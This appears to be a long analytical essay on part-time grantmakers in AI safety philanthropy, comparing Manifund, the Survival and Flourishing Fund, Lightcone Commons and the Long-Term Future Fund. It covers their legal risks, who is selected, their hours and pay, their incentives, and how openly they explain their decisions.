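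An individual with a $30,000 grant was a much less attractive target, since legal fees could use up most of what the estate recovered. But nobody could be sure of this in November 2022, when a researcher living on the grant had to decide whether to keep spending it.

The collapse also shows why it matters who holds the money when a grantmaker agrees to a grant. Once a donor has paid Manifund, the regrantor can still have a budget if the donor goes bankrupt, though the estate might try to recover the donation. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund and on Lightcone Commons, a large part of the money may stay with the funders until the round ends. If a funder gets into financial trouble before then, grantees who were recommended for funding could go unpaid.

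### What the grantmaker risks and what the host bears

Part-time grantmakers who give honest advice seem to face little legal risk. The taxes on managers in sections 4945 and 4966 fall mainly on people with formal authority at the paying organisation. A recommender whom a charity or funder can overrule usually lacks that authority, but someone who also sits on the charity's board, or works there and approves payments, may have it.

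Grantmakers who profit from a grant face a greater risk. Under section 4958, a person with substantial influence over a charity who receives more from it than they gave in return may have to repay the excess and pay a 25% tax on it. Whether a regrantor has that much influence depends on the facts of the case. Manifund generally doesn't let regrantors pay their own salaries. It sometimes lets them fund projects they advise, but holds those grants to a higher standard.

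The federal Volunteer Protection Act of 1997 shields a charity's unpaid grantmakers, like its other volunteers, from many claims over ordinary carelessness, but not over gross negligence or deliberate harm. It doesn't cover anyone who receives more than $500 a year in place of pay, not counting expenses. At the standard 2% fee, an evaluator on Lightcone Commons would pass that limit after directing $25,000. Paid or not, a grantmaker who tells other funders something false and damaging about an applicant could be sued for defamation. This is another reason people are careful about sharing even true warnings.

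The host bears most of the remaining legal responsibility. It has to show why each grant was charitable, keep the records, follow up on the spending where the law requires it, and respond to any claim for the money's return. If it fails badly at these duties, it can owe tax or, in an extreme case, lose its tax exemption, which would affect every other project it supports. A regrantor who makes the same mistake may lose only a budget and some goodwill. Hosts are therefore more cautious than the people who advise them, particularly about politics, companies and payments abroad. Anyone taking on one of these roles should still ask whether the host's insurance covers outside advisers and will pay for a lawyer if an applicant sues.

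## Who is chosen, and why are so many of them working researchers?

Part-time grantmakers have a lot of freedom and little legal liability, so it matters a lot who gets the role. Manifund calls choosing them the most important decision that it and its donors face. The people who choose are usually a small group who already know the candidates or their work.

### How each organisation chooses

The Long-Term Future Fund came closest to ordinary hiring. It publicly advertised for a chair in 2023. Its guest managers in 2021 in effect worked a trial period, since the chair could read their assessments before anyone offered them a longer stay. But the fund struggled to find managers who were good enough and available.

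The Survival and Flourishing Fund invites its recommenders, but for 2026 it also asked the public to suggest candidates, in a request that Survival and Flourishing Corp posted online. The Freedom Track needed people who understood legal and political work against concentrated power, or who could judge AI projects meant to strengthen freedom. For the Fairness Track, the request listed expertise in resisting monopolies in AI and in representing the "global majority", among other things. The theme round on human self-enhancement needed people who knew about brain-computer interfaces, stem cells or mRNA treatments. The request didn't cover the Main Track, which has half of the main round's recommenders, so the Fund probably found that half through its own contacts.

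Manifund has published the most complete criteria. In 2025 anyone could apply to be a regrantor, and Manifund looked for people with good taste, meaning a record of backing people or projects early and being right about them. It compared this skill to angel investing and hiring, and advised regrantors to judge the people more than the idea. It also wanted regrantors with enough free time to look for grants to make, and people who would extend its reach to new places, subjects and organisations.

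At that time Manifund mostly avoided choosing people who already made grants elsewhere, because they could probably get good projects funded without its help. It made an exception for Aidan O'Gara of Longview, which advises large donors and rarely considers grants below $200,000. By 2026 it had relaxed this rule and was keen to invite grantmakers from Coefficient Giving, Longview and the funder Macroscopic, who also come across projects too small or too strange for their employers.

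Manifund (2026) also named 34 people it would like as regrantors, and hoped to give each $50,000 if it raised $2 million. Many had agreed, but Manifund didn't yet know whether the others were interested. It now summarised its criteria as taste, deal flow and "hustle", and asked for at least one of the three. Busy people could still qualify if their jobs regularly turned up good opportunities. Controversial people could qualify too, because Manifund wants funding decisions to come from people who disagree with one another.

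Oliver Habryka personally selects evaluators for Lightcone Commons, and funders can also bring their own. Habryka's team also runs LessWrong, the forum where much of the discussion of AI safety takes place, and Lightcone Commons presents the resulting contacts as an advantage. Evaluators may use pseudonyms, but Habryka is less likely to select people who want to hide their identity, and new funders are less likely to trust them.

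An invitation from Habryka or the Survival and Flourishing Fund does not include any money, because the funders may decide not to trust the person invited. Manifund gives regrantors a budget with the invitation, so a poor choice of regrantor has more immediate consequences.

### What they do for a living

Many recommenders prefer not to be identified. Six of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's twelve recommenders stayed anonymous in 2024, but only three of the twelve did in 2025. At least two of the twelve in the 2026 main round, Zach Stein-Perlman and Zvi Mowshowitz, have since written about it under their own names.

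The table sorts the publicly named people by their main job at the time. Some could go in more than one column. Marius Hobbhahn, for example, runs Apollo Research and also does research there.

| Group | Technical AI researcher | Policy, ethics or strategy specialist | Runs or helps run an organisation | Writer or broadcaster | Grantmaker or investor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival and Flourishing Fund recommenders, 2024 to 2026 (13 people) | 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
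| Manifund's first ten regrantors of 2025 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| Lightcone Commons evaluators confirmed at the launch (8) | 0 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Long-Term Future Fund managers, December 2020 (5) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Long-Term Future Fund at its closure (Parikh and Habryka only) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Active technical researchers are a small minority in every row. Among the 13 named recommenders, only Bálint Gyevnár, who works on making AI systems explain their decisions, clearly qualifies. The others include the bloggers Scott Alexander and Mowshowitz, the podcaster Nathan Labenz, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Irene Solaiman, who works on policy at the AI company Hugging Face. Some of the anonymous recommenders may well be technical researchers, since AI company employees have more reason than bloggers to keep their names private.

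Two of the Lightcone Commons evaluators, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), did technical alignment research for years but now mainly write and campaign. Habryka also hoped to recruit several people closer to current research, including Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, but neither had agreed at the time.

Technical researchers matter more at Manifund than the table suggests. The two counted in the table, Neel Nanda and Joel Becker, gave away about 40% of the money in the 2025 cycle. About a third of the 34 people on Manifund's 2026 list have technical jobs, and several others run research organisations.

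Yet Manifund's criteria don't favour researchers as such. It wants people whose daily work brings them leads on possible grants, and gives the example of someone who is "more of a manager than a researcher". The researchers it picks often fit that description. Nanda leads a team at Google DeepMind and mentors people early in their careers. Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez lead teams at Anthropic. Someone who works alone on a hard technical problem may understand research just as well but meet far fewer people who need funding.

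### Four researchers and what they funded

Hubinger leads a team at Anthropic that deliberately tests whether alignment methods fail. Besides helping to start Timaeus, he contributed to three grants that show quite different uses of a personal budget:

- Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, received $335,000 in late 2023 from Hubinger, Tristan Hume, who is also at Anthropic, and Marcus Abramovitch. Apollo already had about $2 million from other funders.
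- ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, received $38,000 from Hubinger and Becker. It was then a part-time operation with a budget of $35,000 a year, and the money let its founder, Jordan Schneider, do less paid consulting.
- MATS, where Hubinger mentors researchers, also received money from him. Manifund was less enthusiastic about this grant than about his grants to individual MATS mentees, who had less money and were harder for other funders to see.

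In January 2024 Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, gave $190,000 to a project by a PhD student and an undergraduate. They used it to pay consultants to help write about 3,600 test questions on dangerous knowledge, such as how to make weapons or attack computer systems. The questions became the WMDP benchmark, which researchers use to check whether they have removed such knowledge from a model. Hendrycks worked on this kind of problem himself, so he was well placed to judge why the field lacked a good test and whether two students could build one. A committee could also have made the grant, but its members would have needed to make the same judgments.

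As chief executive of MATS, Ryan Kidd sees a steady supply of new researchers looking for their next position. He has also made grants outside MATS, to the forecasting scenario *AI 2027* and the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. He gave $10,000 to Apart Research, which organises research events for newcomers, when it was short of money in 2025. Richard Ngo, an independent researcher, gave it $100,000. According to Manifund, Ngo wrote that a culture of "hands-on experimentation" was probably the best form of outreach for AI safety and that Apart had done it well.

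Leo Gao is the clearest case of a researcher who wanted to make grants without making it his job. He left the logistics of the microgrants program to Manifund.

### The case for researchers

Working researchers' most obvious advantage is that their technical judgment is current. AI research changes quickly, and a proposal may look original to someone who last did research three years ago but not to someone who read four similar papers last month. A researcher can also tell when a modest-sounding experiment would settle an important question. Employees of AI companies also know things they often can't share, such as which problems their companies are already working on, so they could choose grants better than an outsider who read the same application.

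Access to unadvertised projects may matter even more. In October 2023 Becker learned that Rob Long, an expert on whether AI systems could be conscious, wanted to research the question but wasn't sure he should ask for money. Long needed little more than a desk and access to AI models, and had useful contacts at the leading companies. Becker found it "preposterous" that someone in Long's position would hesitate, and paid $7,200 for five weeks of his time, which Long would otherwise have spent applying for jobs. Long hadn't applied for a grant, so a funder relying on an open call could not have found the project.

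Manifund also argues that a regranting program can recruit experts more easily than a foundation and expand faster. People who know enough to be excellent program officers can usually do important work themselves, and a foundation has to persuade them to give it up. Regrantors can keep their jobs and watch for opportunities as they work. To expand, a foundation has to recruit, train and manage each new employee, while a regranting program can raise the budget of a regrantor who chooses well.

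These arguments support choosing insiders with good contacts more clearly than they support choosing technical researchers. Becker joined METR's technical staff only in 2025, after he had found Long. Abramovitch, whose background is in running a hedge fund, is named beside three of the six early grants or pairs of grants that Manifund highlighted in 2026, as many as Hubinger. One of the three is a pair that he and Austin Chen chose in July 2023 with no technical researcher involved: $25,000 for the independent researcher Joseph Bloom and $2,500 for Neuronpedia, a tool for looking inside AI models.

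The sample is small and flattering, since Manifund chose the six items itself. Abramovitch may also have relied on researchers' private advice or, in the case of Timaeus, on their public comments. But if technical expertise were essential for finding good projects, it would be surprising for an investor to do so well on this list.

### The first $100,000 and the last $100,000

One of Manifund's arguments for part-time grantmakers is that many people's first $100,000 of grants will be better spent than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000. Everyone knows of a few good opportunities that others have missed, but a professional who has to give away many millions will use up the best ones and move on to weaker ones.

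This can be true even if the professional is much better at the job. Suppose a professional has $20 million. The first dollar does 10 units of good, and the value of each further dollar falls in a straight line to 2 at the last dollar. A researcher called Dana knows fewer projects and judges them less well. Her first dollar does 4 units of good, and the value falls to 1 after $200,000.

A donor should move some money from the professional to Dana, even though the professional's grants average 6 units of good per dollar and Dana's would average 2.5. The professional's last $100,000 does only about 2 units of good per dollar, while Dana's first $100,000 would average 3.25. Her second $100,000 would average only 1.75, so the donor should stop at about $133,000, where her next dollar would also do about 2 units of good.

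Diminishing returns justify giving many people small budgets. This doesn't mean that part-timers have better judgment or should replace professionals. The comparison depends on several assumptions.

One is that the professional's last grants really are weak. This is plausible for a foundation whose budget is growing faster than the number of good projects it can find. It was less plausible for the Long-Term Future Fund in autumn 2023, when the managers were holding back applications they wanted to approve. An extra $100,000 for the fund would have gone to projects they already thought were good. A professional's last grants may also be weak because the professional lacks time to investigate, in which case hiring an assistant might help more than finding another Dana.

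The claim also assumes that people's first choices differ. If Dana and three colleagues all have lunch with the same promising researcher, they may all pick the same project first. The fourth to support it adds money to a project that already has some, which is worth less. Manifund's regrantors can see one another's grants and sometimes follow them, so this happens in practice.

However, Manifund acknowledges that grantmaking may be a skill that improves with experience, and that budgets may therefore go further with experienced grantmakers. If so, people have their best opportunities at the start, before their judgment has had time to improve, and Dana's curve might even rise before it falls.

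Finally, the claim covers only the first $100,000. Nanda, Becker and Kidd each gave much more than that in the 2025 cycle. At least $715,000 of the $2.0 million, more than a third, came after a grantmaker's first $100,000. The argument from untouched opportunities doesn't show that these later grants were excellent, though they may have been, because a mentor meets new people every year and so finds new opportunities.

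Manifund has a different argument for giving some people larger budgets. It compares budgets to votes, and thinks people who have chosen well should get more votes, much as a prediction market gives more influence to people who forecast well. This would concentrate money on the best regrantors, whereas the argument about the first $100,000 favours spreading it thinly. Manifund's larger plan for 2026 combines the two approaches, with $200,000 each for 15 proven regrantors and $50,000 each for another 20.

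### The costs of relying on insiders

Researchers who make grants have less time for research. Manifund suggests spending at least five hours a month on grantmaking, or 60 hours a year. If Dana's involvement makes $100,000 of grants 10% more valuable, those 60 hours are worth $10,000, or about $167 an hour. That is a good return for most people, but perhaps not for one of the few researchers who can lead an important project. With a budget of $450,000 and the same hours, the figure rises to $750 an hour. A small budget is therefore a poor use of Dana's time, even though it makes the best use of her grant opportunities.

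Controlling money can also change how colleagues behave. In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Mowshowitz (2026) worries that a larger role in funding could make the information evaluators depend on less honest. He thinks people trust him to assess projects because he spends his time trying to understand things and sharing what he learns. If he concentrated on steering money instead, he might lose the qualities that made him useful. He is less worried now because serving four times at the Survival and Flourishing Fund has not had this effect. A researcher who needs frank conversations with junior colleagues might have more to lose.

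The networks that supply good projects can also be narrow. Rebecca Kagan noticed at the Long-Term Future Fund that busy experts were easier on people they knew. At Manifund, several of the 2025 regrantors, including Hobbhahn, Lisa Thiergart and Tamay Besiroglu, had first received Manifund grants, and the 2026 list has a category for successful grantees. This gives more influence to people who have done good work, as Manifund intends, but it also means that each generation of grantees helps to choose the next, and researchers outside the network have to hope that a member notices them.

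Manifund wants broad coverage and admits that its list needs more people with unusual networks. It placed only one person in that category, Noah Birnbaum, a college student on leave to work at the AI safety centre Constellation. In 2025 it also said it wanted regrantors from competing AI companies. The 2026 list describes six people as working at Anthropic and one at Google DeepMind, but nobody as currently working at OpenAI. The list is broader in other ways, with people from policy, law, journalism and protest movements.

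Researchers may also favour their own agenda, often without noticing. They have usually chosen their subject because they think it is important, so a proposal that extends it will seem important too. Hendrycks, for example, co-authored the paper that introduced the WMDP benchmark, which he had helped to fund. His closeness to the work probably helped him see its value, and Manifund counts the project among its best grants. But an outsider can't easily tell how much of his enthusiasm came from knowledge and how much from his stake in the research.

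Grantmakers who work at AI companies can have a more awkward conflict of interest. Hubinger and Hume, who work at Anthropic, helped to fund Apollo, which has since tested Anthropic's models before release. Early support from a company's employees doesn't make an evaluator lenient toward that company, and in 2023 few people outside the companies understood this work well enough to fund it. Still, it would be healthier for an evaluator to get most of its early money from people who don't work for the companies it may test.

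The S-process offers some protection against this kind of favouritism because it combines several people's judgments. In 2025, MIRI's president, Soares, and its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, were two of the six Main Track recommenders. The round recommended $1.6 million for MIRI, but only $46,000 came from the Main Track. Nearly all the rest came from the Freedom Track, where neither was a recommender. The published figures therefore give little reason to suspect that the two directed the money to their own organisation, though the figures can't show how much people with similar views about AI influenced one another.

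### Recommenders without enough practice

In *SFF is very suboptimal*, Stein-Perlman complained that many of the 2026 recommenders were inexperienced or misunderstood their curves, and that several were "predictably bad choices". He didn't name those several or explain what should have warned the organisers, so nobody outside the round can check that last claim. Ethan Ashkie's published corrections covered the software and procedures, not the quality of the recommenders.

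Expertise in AI doesn't teach a first-time recommender to judge an applicant's finances or predict what other funders will do, and it doesn't help much in detecting deception. Habryka notes that applicants have a reason to sell themselves hard, and one reader of his launch post had seen manipulative people win grants. A foundation employee who has been misled a few times may have learned what to look for, and can ask a colleague who remembers the applicant.

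Stein-Perlman acknowledges that funders can, in theory, ignore a bad recommender. But that person would still have some influence through the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which in 2025 gave every recommender equal weight, whatever the funder thought of them. If it did the same in 2026, a recommender whom both funders distrusted still had about a twelfth of the influence over $10.40 million, or nearly $900,000.

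Better selection and training would help with some of this, and Mowshowitz's experience suggests that practice does too. By the 2026 round he knew the process well and had assessed many of the applicants before, but he still felt badly short of time and found it impossible to keep more than 200 applications in his head. At Lightcone Commons he plans to consider only projects in his main areas of interest.

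### What evidence would settle it

Almost everyone on both sides accepts that researchers know things that professional grantmakers don't, and that professionals learn from experience. They disagree about which advantage produces better grants, and a suitable comparison could test this.

The simplest test would be to give the same applications to working researchers and experienced program officers, and ask each person to rank them without seeing the others' rankings. Both groups would need the same number of hours, or the test would mainly measure the effect of having more time. Where the groups disagreed, a funder could choose at random which group's ranking to follow. Two or three years later, judges who didn't know which group had chosen each project would assess what it had achieved.

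Lightcone Commons could do something close to this with fairly little effort. Its evaluators already include a full-time grantmaker, Lowe Lundin, as well as writers and heads of organisations, and each submits a funding order. If the platform saved each order as it stood before discussions began, it could later check whose early favourites had done best. The projects that only one type of evaluator liked would be the most informative.

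The judges would need to follow up rejected projects as well as funded ones, because a researcher's advantage might lie in rejecting plausible proposals that a generalist would have funded. Rejected projects often disappear or find money elsewhere. The judges also should not rely on how much money a project raised afterwards, because many later funders belong to the same network and may have heard the same recommendations.

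Sample size is also a problem. If 40% of one group's grants succeed and 30% of the other's do, a study would need about 350 grants from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance. It would need even more if most of the value comes from a few great successes. Manifund's regrantors had made 331 grants in total by mid-2026.

A smaller study could still answer some narrower questions. Comparing each regrantor's first ten grants with their next ten would show whether practice helps, though the study would have to account for the possibility that the best opportunities came early. Comparing researchers' grants inside and outside their own specialty would help show whether technical knowledge matters. If they do no better inside it, their advantage probably comes from their contacts, and a program could look for well-connected people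 whose research time is less valuable.

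## How many hours does the work take, and what does it pay?

Whether a researcher's time is too valuable for grantmaking depends partly on how many hours the role takes. Organisations usually ask for a modest number of hours, but grantmakers tend to report working more.

| Role | Hours the organisation asks for | Hours in practice | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommender, Survival and Flourishing Fund | 30 per round | Over 30, sometimes several times as many | The two recommenders who wrote about 2026 mention none |
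| Evaluator, Lightcone Commons | At least 40 to 50 to start, plus 20 to 30 per round | Much more for many evaluators, by the platform's own forecast | 2% of the money they direct |
| Manager, Long-Term Future Fund | A minority of working time | Roughly 3,000 a year for the whole committee in 2023 | Some worked as volunteers, others for pay |
| Regrantor, Manifund | At least 5 a month | About 7 per grant in the 2025 cycle, if everyone worked the minimum | None in 2023 |

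### Thirty hours for 200 applications

Zach Stein-Perlman writes in *SFF is very suboptimal* that the organisers told recommenders the 2026 round would require only 30 hours, but that the compulsory tasks alone took much more. He had expected most other recommenders to exceed 30 hours, but thought he could stop there. Mowshowitz has also consistently spent more than 30 hours.

The one-hour skim of 150 to 200 applications left recommenders 18 to 24 seconds to open each one, look at the top and choose a score. At a more realistic two minutes each, 200 applications would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, more than a fifth of the 30 hours.

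Ethan Ashkie replied that the required work was the same as in 2025 apart from the longer skim, but he didn't defend the 30-hour estimate. At two minutes each, the 80 or so extra applications would add 2 hours and 40 minutes, so they probably explain only a small part of the overrun, and the estimate must have been too low even before applications increased.

Each recommender had to form 50 opinions, which is the larger problem. After a one-hour skim, 29 hours remain, or about 35 minutes per opinion. If the compulsory meetings took eight hours, recommenders had about 25 minutes per opinion to read the application, check its claims, draw a curve and write notes. Mowshowitz adds that the procedures required recommenders to revisit all the applications several times, with little benefit.

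Stein-Perlman still thinks he could have made good recommendations in 30 hours if he had been free to choose how to spend them. That is plausible for someone who already knows many of the applicants, but he would presumably have saved the time by ignoring most of those he didn't know.

### How Mowshowitz's job changed after 2021

In Mowshowitz's first round, in 2021, six recommenders allocated $9.6 million. They held four long meetings, and between them talked to some applicants and did their own research. Mowshowitz already thought this was far too little time. Usually only one person investigated an organisation, and not for very long, and some six- or seven-figure grants were made after remarkably little work.

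But the decisions were easier then, because the round had more money than good projects to fund. Any one of the six would have handed back a substantial part of the money if given all of it, and an applicant mostly just had to be good enough. In 2026 Mowshowitz would have been happy for his choices to get vastly more money than the round had. Recommenders now had to decide which good projects would go without funding, which takes more work than deciding whether each project is good enough.

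The 12 recommenders of 2026 directed a total of $52.7 million, not counting the synthetic recommender's share. That is about $4.4 million each, up from $1.6 million in 2021. A recommender who worked only 30 hours would have directed about $146,000 per hour in 2026 and $53,000 in 2021.

At those rates, more hours seem likely to cost the funders little, but the hours are hard to find. Another 30 hours from each of the 12 recommenders at $100 an hour would cost $36,000, less than 0.1% of the money they directed. Mowshowitz wrote after the 2021 round that he could not practically have doubled his time, and that paying him enough to drop other work would not have been cheap. He guessed that the same was true of most of his colleagues.

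### Help from AI tools

In 2021 Mowshowitz wanted assistants to investigate every applicant before the recommenders started, summarise papers and check facts. By 2026 AI tools were doing some of this work, and the Fund's organisers had added AI to the process in between five and ten ways. One tool compared a recommender's notes with a checklist of seven features that had made earlier notes useful, and suggested improvements. The organisers meant these suggestions as a nudge, but at least one recommender seems to have thought the checklist was compulsory.

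Mowshowitz found that the AI tools helped a lot. Improvements during the round brought big gains, and he thought many more would be easy to make. Stein-Perlman was less impressed, and thought AI summaries were a poor substitute for reading shorter applications. He also complained that the software often showed confusing AI-generated names instead of applicants' own project names. Ashkie replied that people had assigned those names by hand.

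A summary saves the most time on an application that the recommender would have rejected anyway. It is riskier for an unusual project, because it may leave out the detail that would have made a reader curious or suspicious. Neither recommender describes checking summaries against the full applications, so it is hard to tell how often this happened.

Lightcone Commons gives its evaluators a set of AI tools and a generous language model allowance, and lets them decide how to work. Oliver Habryka disliked the Fund's checklist approach and planned to rebuild the tools from scratch.

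### Pay for fund managers and regrantors

The Long-Term Future Fund relied on volunteers in 2020, but some of its people were later paid. By October 2023, Linchuan Zhang was a contractor, and Caleb Parikh was the only full-time employee of EA Funds. EA Funds still asks people who offer to work there whether they want paid or voluntary work.

The clearest figures come from the search for a full-time chair. Zhang and colleagues offered $120,000 to $240,000 a year, or roughly $60 to $120 an hour, and would have considered someone part-time, ideally for at least 20 hours a week. Zhang thought a good chair could add $500,000 to $5 million of value a year, more than even the top salary. The notice gives no rate for ordinary managers.

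The Animal Welfare Fund, a sister fund of the Long-Term Future Fund, advertised part-time manager roles at $60 an hour for at least six hours a week, or at least $360 a week (AWF, 2024). Its full-time managers would earn $60,000 to $100,000 a year, or about $29 to $48 an hour, plus benefits. Paying part-timers more per hour makes sense if they have good alternatives and get no benefits. The Long-Term Future Fund may have paid more or less.

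One manager estimated that the committee did the work of 1.5 full-time people, which is about 3,000 hours a year. That is nearly three and a half hours for each of the 878 applications in the year to March 2023, including meetings and administration. At the Survival and Flourishing Fund, each application gets three opinions of 25 to 35 minutes, or 75 to 105 minutes in total, although its grants are usually several times larger. Most of this difference may disappear if recommenders work two or three times the official hours.

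Grantmakers also spend much of their time on work other than judging applications. Zhang and colleagues described an imaginary day in which the future chair works about eight hours. The chair spends 40 minutes on one urgent application, an hour voting on others and 40 minutes discussing controversial grants with colleagues. Most of the remaining time goes on email, a possible new scoring method and a whistleblower's complaint about a grantee, and the day ends with a call to a donor at 10:30 p.m.

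Regrantors have more control over their workload. The 22 regrantors Manifund lists have made an average of 15 grants each. A regrantor who worked Manifund's suggested minimum through the 15 months of the 2025 cycle would have worked 75 hours. At that minimum, Ryan Kidd would have spent about two hours on each of his 38 grants, though he may well have worked longer.

Paying for those 75 hours at the Animal Welfare Fund's rate would cost $4,500. That is small compared with a budget of $100,000 or more, so a regranting program could probably afford to pay its regrantors, as the Future Fund did.

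A reader of Stein-Perlman's post asked whether the Survival and Flourishing Fund pays its recommenders, and how much. Neither that post nor Mowshowitz's mentions a fee.

### The 2% fee at Lightcone Commons

Lightcone Commons predicts that its fees will be slightly lower than industry salaries but higher than almost any other nonprofit pay. If the first round distributed $45 million on the advice of 15 evaluators, the fees would total $900,000, an average of $60,000 per evaluator. With only the eight evaluators confirmed at launch, the average would be $112,500.

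The real average is probably lower. The waiver on the Long-Term Future Fund's contribution cuts the total by about $40,000, and Lightcone gives discounts to the largest funders. An evaluator who already works for a funder may pass the fee to that employer or give it up. Funders can also choose projects themselves, without going through an evaluator.

Even so, the hourly pay could be very good. A new evaluator who spent 60 to 80 hours on the first round and earned $60,000 would make $750 to $1,000 an hour. At 200 hours, the rate would still be $300 an hour, five times the Animal Welfare Fund's. But an evaluator who directed only $500,000 would earn $10,000 for the same work, and one no funder trusted would earn nothing.

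An evaluator earns the fee by being trusted with money, and receives it long before anyone knows how the grants turned out. Good advice should lead to that trust eventually, but a new funder who spends ten hours reading evaluations is partly judging how well the evaluators write and argue.

The fee also makes small grants less attractive to evaluators. An evaluator earns $20,000 for directing $1 million, whether it goes to one organisation or to 40 projects at $25,000 each. If the large grant takes 20 hours to investigate and each small one takes three, the evaluator earns $1,000 an hour for the large grant and about $167 an hour for the small ones. Yet Lightcone Commons argues that many of the most effective grants are small.

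Advising a funder to wait is even worse financially for the evaluator. In 2021 the Survival and Flourishing Fund let recommenders save money for a later round by assigning it to an imaginary organisation called "hold". An evaluator on Lightcone Commons who persuades a funder to save $1 million gives up $20,000 in fees, at least until the funder comes back.

Working on the platform for years should reduce these temptations, because an evaluator who pads a list with weak projects could lose far more in later fees than the padding earns them. Rivals also have a reason to point out padding, but they have much less reason to object when an evaluator encourages a funder to give more overall, since some of the extra money may go through them. A fixed payment per round would remove the bias toward large sums, but careless evaluators would then earn as much as diligent ones.

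### Interruptions, friends and the contest for money

Thirty hours is less than one working week, but recommenders can't do it all in one week. Over three months, it averages about two and a half hours a week, and Mowshowitz complains that much of the required work came in small pieces. For a researcher who needs whole days of concentration, the interruptions may be a bigger problem than the total time.

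It is also hard to know when to stop working. Mowshowitz points out that a recommender may direct as much money as they will earn in their lifetime. He can always learn more about an organisation or try to steer more funding, so the job is now "largely continuous" for him.

Competition adds to the pressure to work more hours. Stein-Perlman noticed that recommenders who spend more time tend to get larger budgets, so anyone who wants more influence has to keep working. If all 12 put in another 20 hours, the funders may get better advice, but some of the effort will cancel out because the recommenders can't all increase their share. The gaps between budgets have also grown. In 2021 the recommender with the largest budget directed about twice as much money as the one with the smallest, while in 2026 the average Freedom Track recommender directed more than four times as much as the average Main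 Track one. On Lightcone Commons, an evaluator who persuades a funder to give another $500,000 also earns another $10,000.

Grantmaking also complicates friendships. In 2021 a conflict of interest kept Mowshowitz out of the decision on Lightcone, and he believes it missed out on a decent amount of money that he would have given. He also worried that if he explained how he chose grants, people would learn to fake what he was looking for, and he would wonder whether his conversations with them were genuine. He now expects wise new donors to have the same fear when they start giving money away.

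Grantmakers also have to disappoint most applicants. The Long-Term Future Fund rejected about 70% of applications even in its busiest year, and the field is so small that some of those applicants were bound to be the managers' colleagues or friends. The notice for the chair's job discouraged applications from people who "really don't like disappointing people".

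## How much do they explain their decisions in public?

Explaining a grant takes time that a part-time grantmaker could spend on the next application. In the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019), a report on a single round, the managers gave reasons for all 21 grants. Five years later, Zhang, Parikh and colleagues (2024), in *May 2023 to March 2024*, gave reasons for six grants out of 141. The other large programs differ just as widely:

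| | Grants and amounts | Who decided | Reasons and doubts | Disagreement | Rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2019 | All | A named manager signs each write-up | Every grant, in anything from two sentences to over a thousand words | Sometimes | Only recommendations that the host charity did not fund |
| Long-Term Future Fund, 2023–24 | Most, some without the grantee's name | A named committee | Six grants | In a few write-ups | A total, plus invented examples |
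| Manifund's regrantors | All | A named regrantor | Usually a comment | If someone chooses to comment | Proposals are public whether or not anyone funds them |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | Nearly all | A track, not a person | None | Only as differences between the tracks' amounts | None, though a second list shows some near misses |

### The long write-ups of 2019

The manager most excited about a grant usually wrote the explanation, and its length depended on how much time they had. Matt Wage used two sentences to explain a $40,000 grant to Shahar Avin, who ran role-playing exercises about AI strategy. Wage cited Avin's past work and the recommendations of "multiple people we trust". A donor could tell that the grant had supporters, but not who they were or what they liked about it.

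Oliver Habryka wrote up 13 of the 21 grants at much greater length. He thought funders gave too little feedback, so he tried to give his real reasons, even where a more conventional argument would have been easier to defend. He also described his biggest hesitations, and hoped the write-ups would help readers understand his future decisions.

Some of his disclosures were awkward. He recommended $20,000 for Connor Flexman while explaining that they lived in the same house and that he had seen no evidence of Flexman's judgment that an outsider could verify. He said a $10,000 grant to Orpheus Lummis was the one he felt least sure of. Alongside a grant to AI Safety Camp, he summarised another funder's worry that a bad experience at the camp could drive talented people away from the field.

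Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers and explained each recommendation in nearly the same way, saying that the research looked promising and that Zhu had learned a lot about AI safety from talking to the researcher. One of the three had co-founded a software company with Zhu. Few readers could have judged the research, but even these short write-ups showed how much the decisions relied on personal acquaintance.

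The report also listed two recommendations that the Centre for Effective Altruism, the fund's host, did not fund and that private donors paid for instead. One was for $28,000 to give mathematics olympiad contestants copies of a Harry Potter fan novel about scientific thinking. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) has a similar list, though the managers didn't write up every item.

### What a reader could check about one grant

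The fund gave $30,000 to Alex Turner, a PhD student in computer science who had applied for money to spend less time teaching and more on alignment research. He had proposed a way to limit an AI system's side effects so that, for example, a system told to make paperclips might stop after a few thousand.

Habryka's write-up starts with extracts from the application, which let readers compare the request with the decision. His reasons were that Turner had worked through many mathematics textbooks and reviewed them publicly, had started on open problems without waiting to feel fully prepared, and had quickly come up with new ideas. Anyone could look up the reviews and ideas on LessWrong.

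Habryka then explained his doubts. He thought research on limiting side effects was very unlikely to solve the core problems of alignment, and several researchers he had asked agreed. He was supporting the way Turner worked rather than the direction of the research. He also admitted that he had mostly deferred to other researchers who were excited about it, and that without them he would have recommended a smaller grant or none.

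A reader could therefore disagree with a particular step. For example, someone who thinks a good method can't make up for a poor research direction would have a clear reason to oppose the grant. A donor who trusted Habryka's judgment of research would learn that he had barely used it here. But the people he deferred to are unnamed, so readers could not check the opinions that determined his decision.

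The write-up also let readers follow his thinking over time. In *April 2023* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), Habryka explained a new $220,000 grant to Turner. He still disagreed with the direction of the research, but Turner had found more in it than Habryka expected, and he thought this made further support more valuable. Only one of the three earlier grants he listed there had a public write-up, and the list left out the 2019 grant.

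### Why the managers wrote less

Habryka's explanations were already getting shorter by the time of the Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020). He wrote there that the pandemic had disrupted his plans for a longer set of explanations, and that he was cutting his hours because he had become less excited about what the fund could achieve at the margin.

Asya Bergal later stopped requiring write-ups because the managers were overwhelmed with applications. A public database of grants replaced the detailed reports, the last of which covered 2021. Bergal hoped managers would still publish explanations on their own, but in hindsight she thought it was obvious that they wouldn't without active encouragement. She saw a trade-off between adding to public knowledge and making more good grants, and she preferred making more good grants, though she accepted that others might reasonably disagree.

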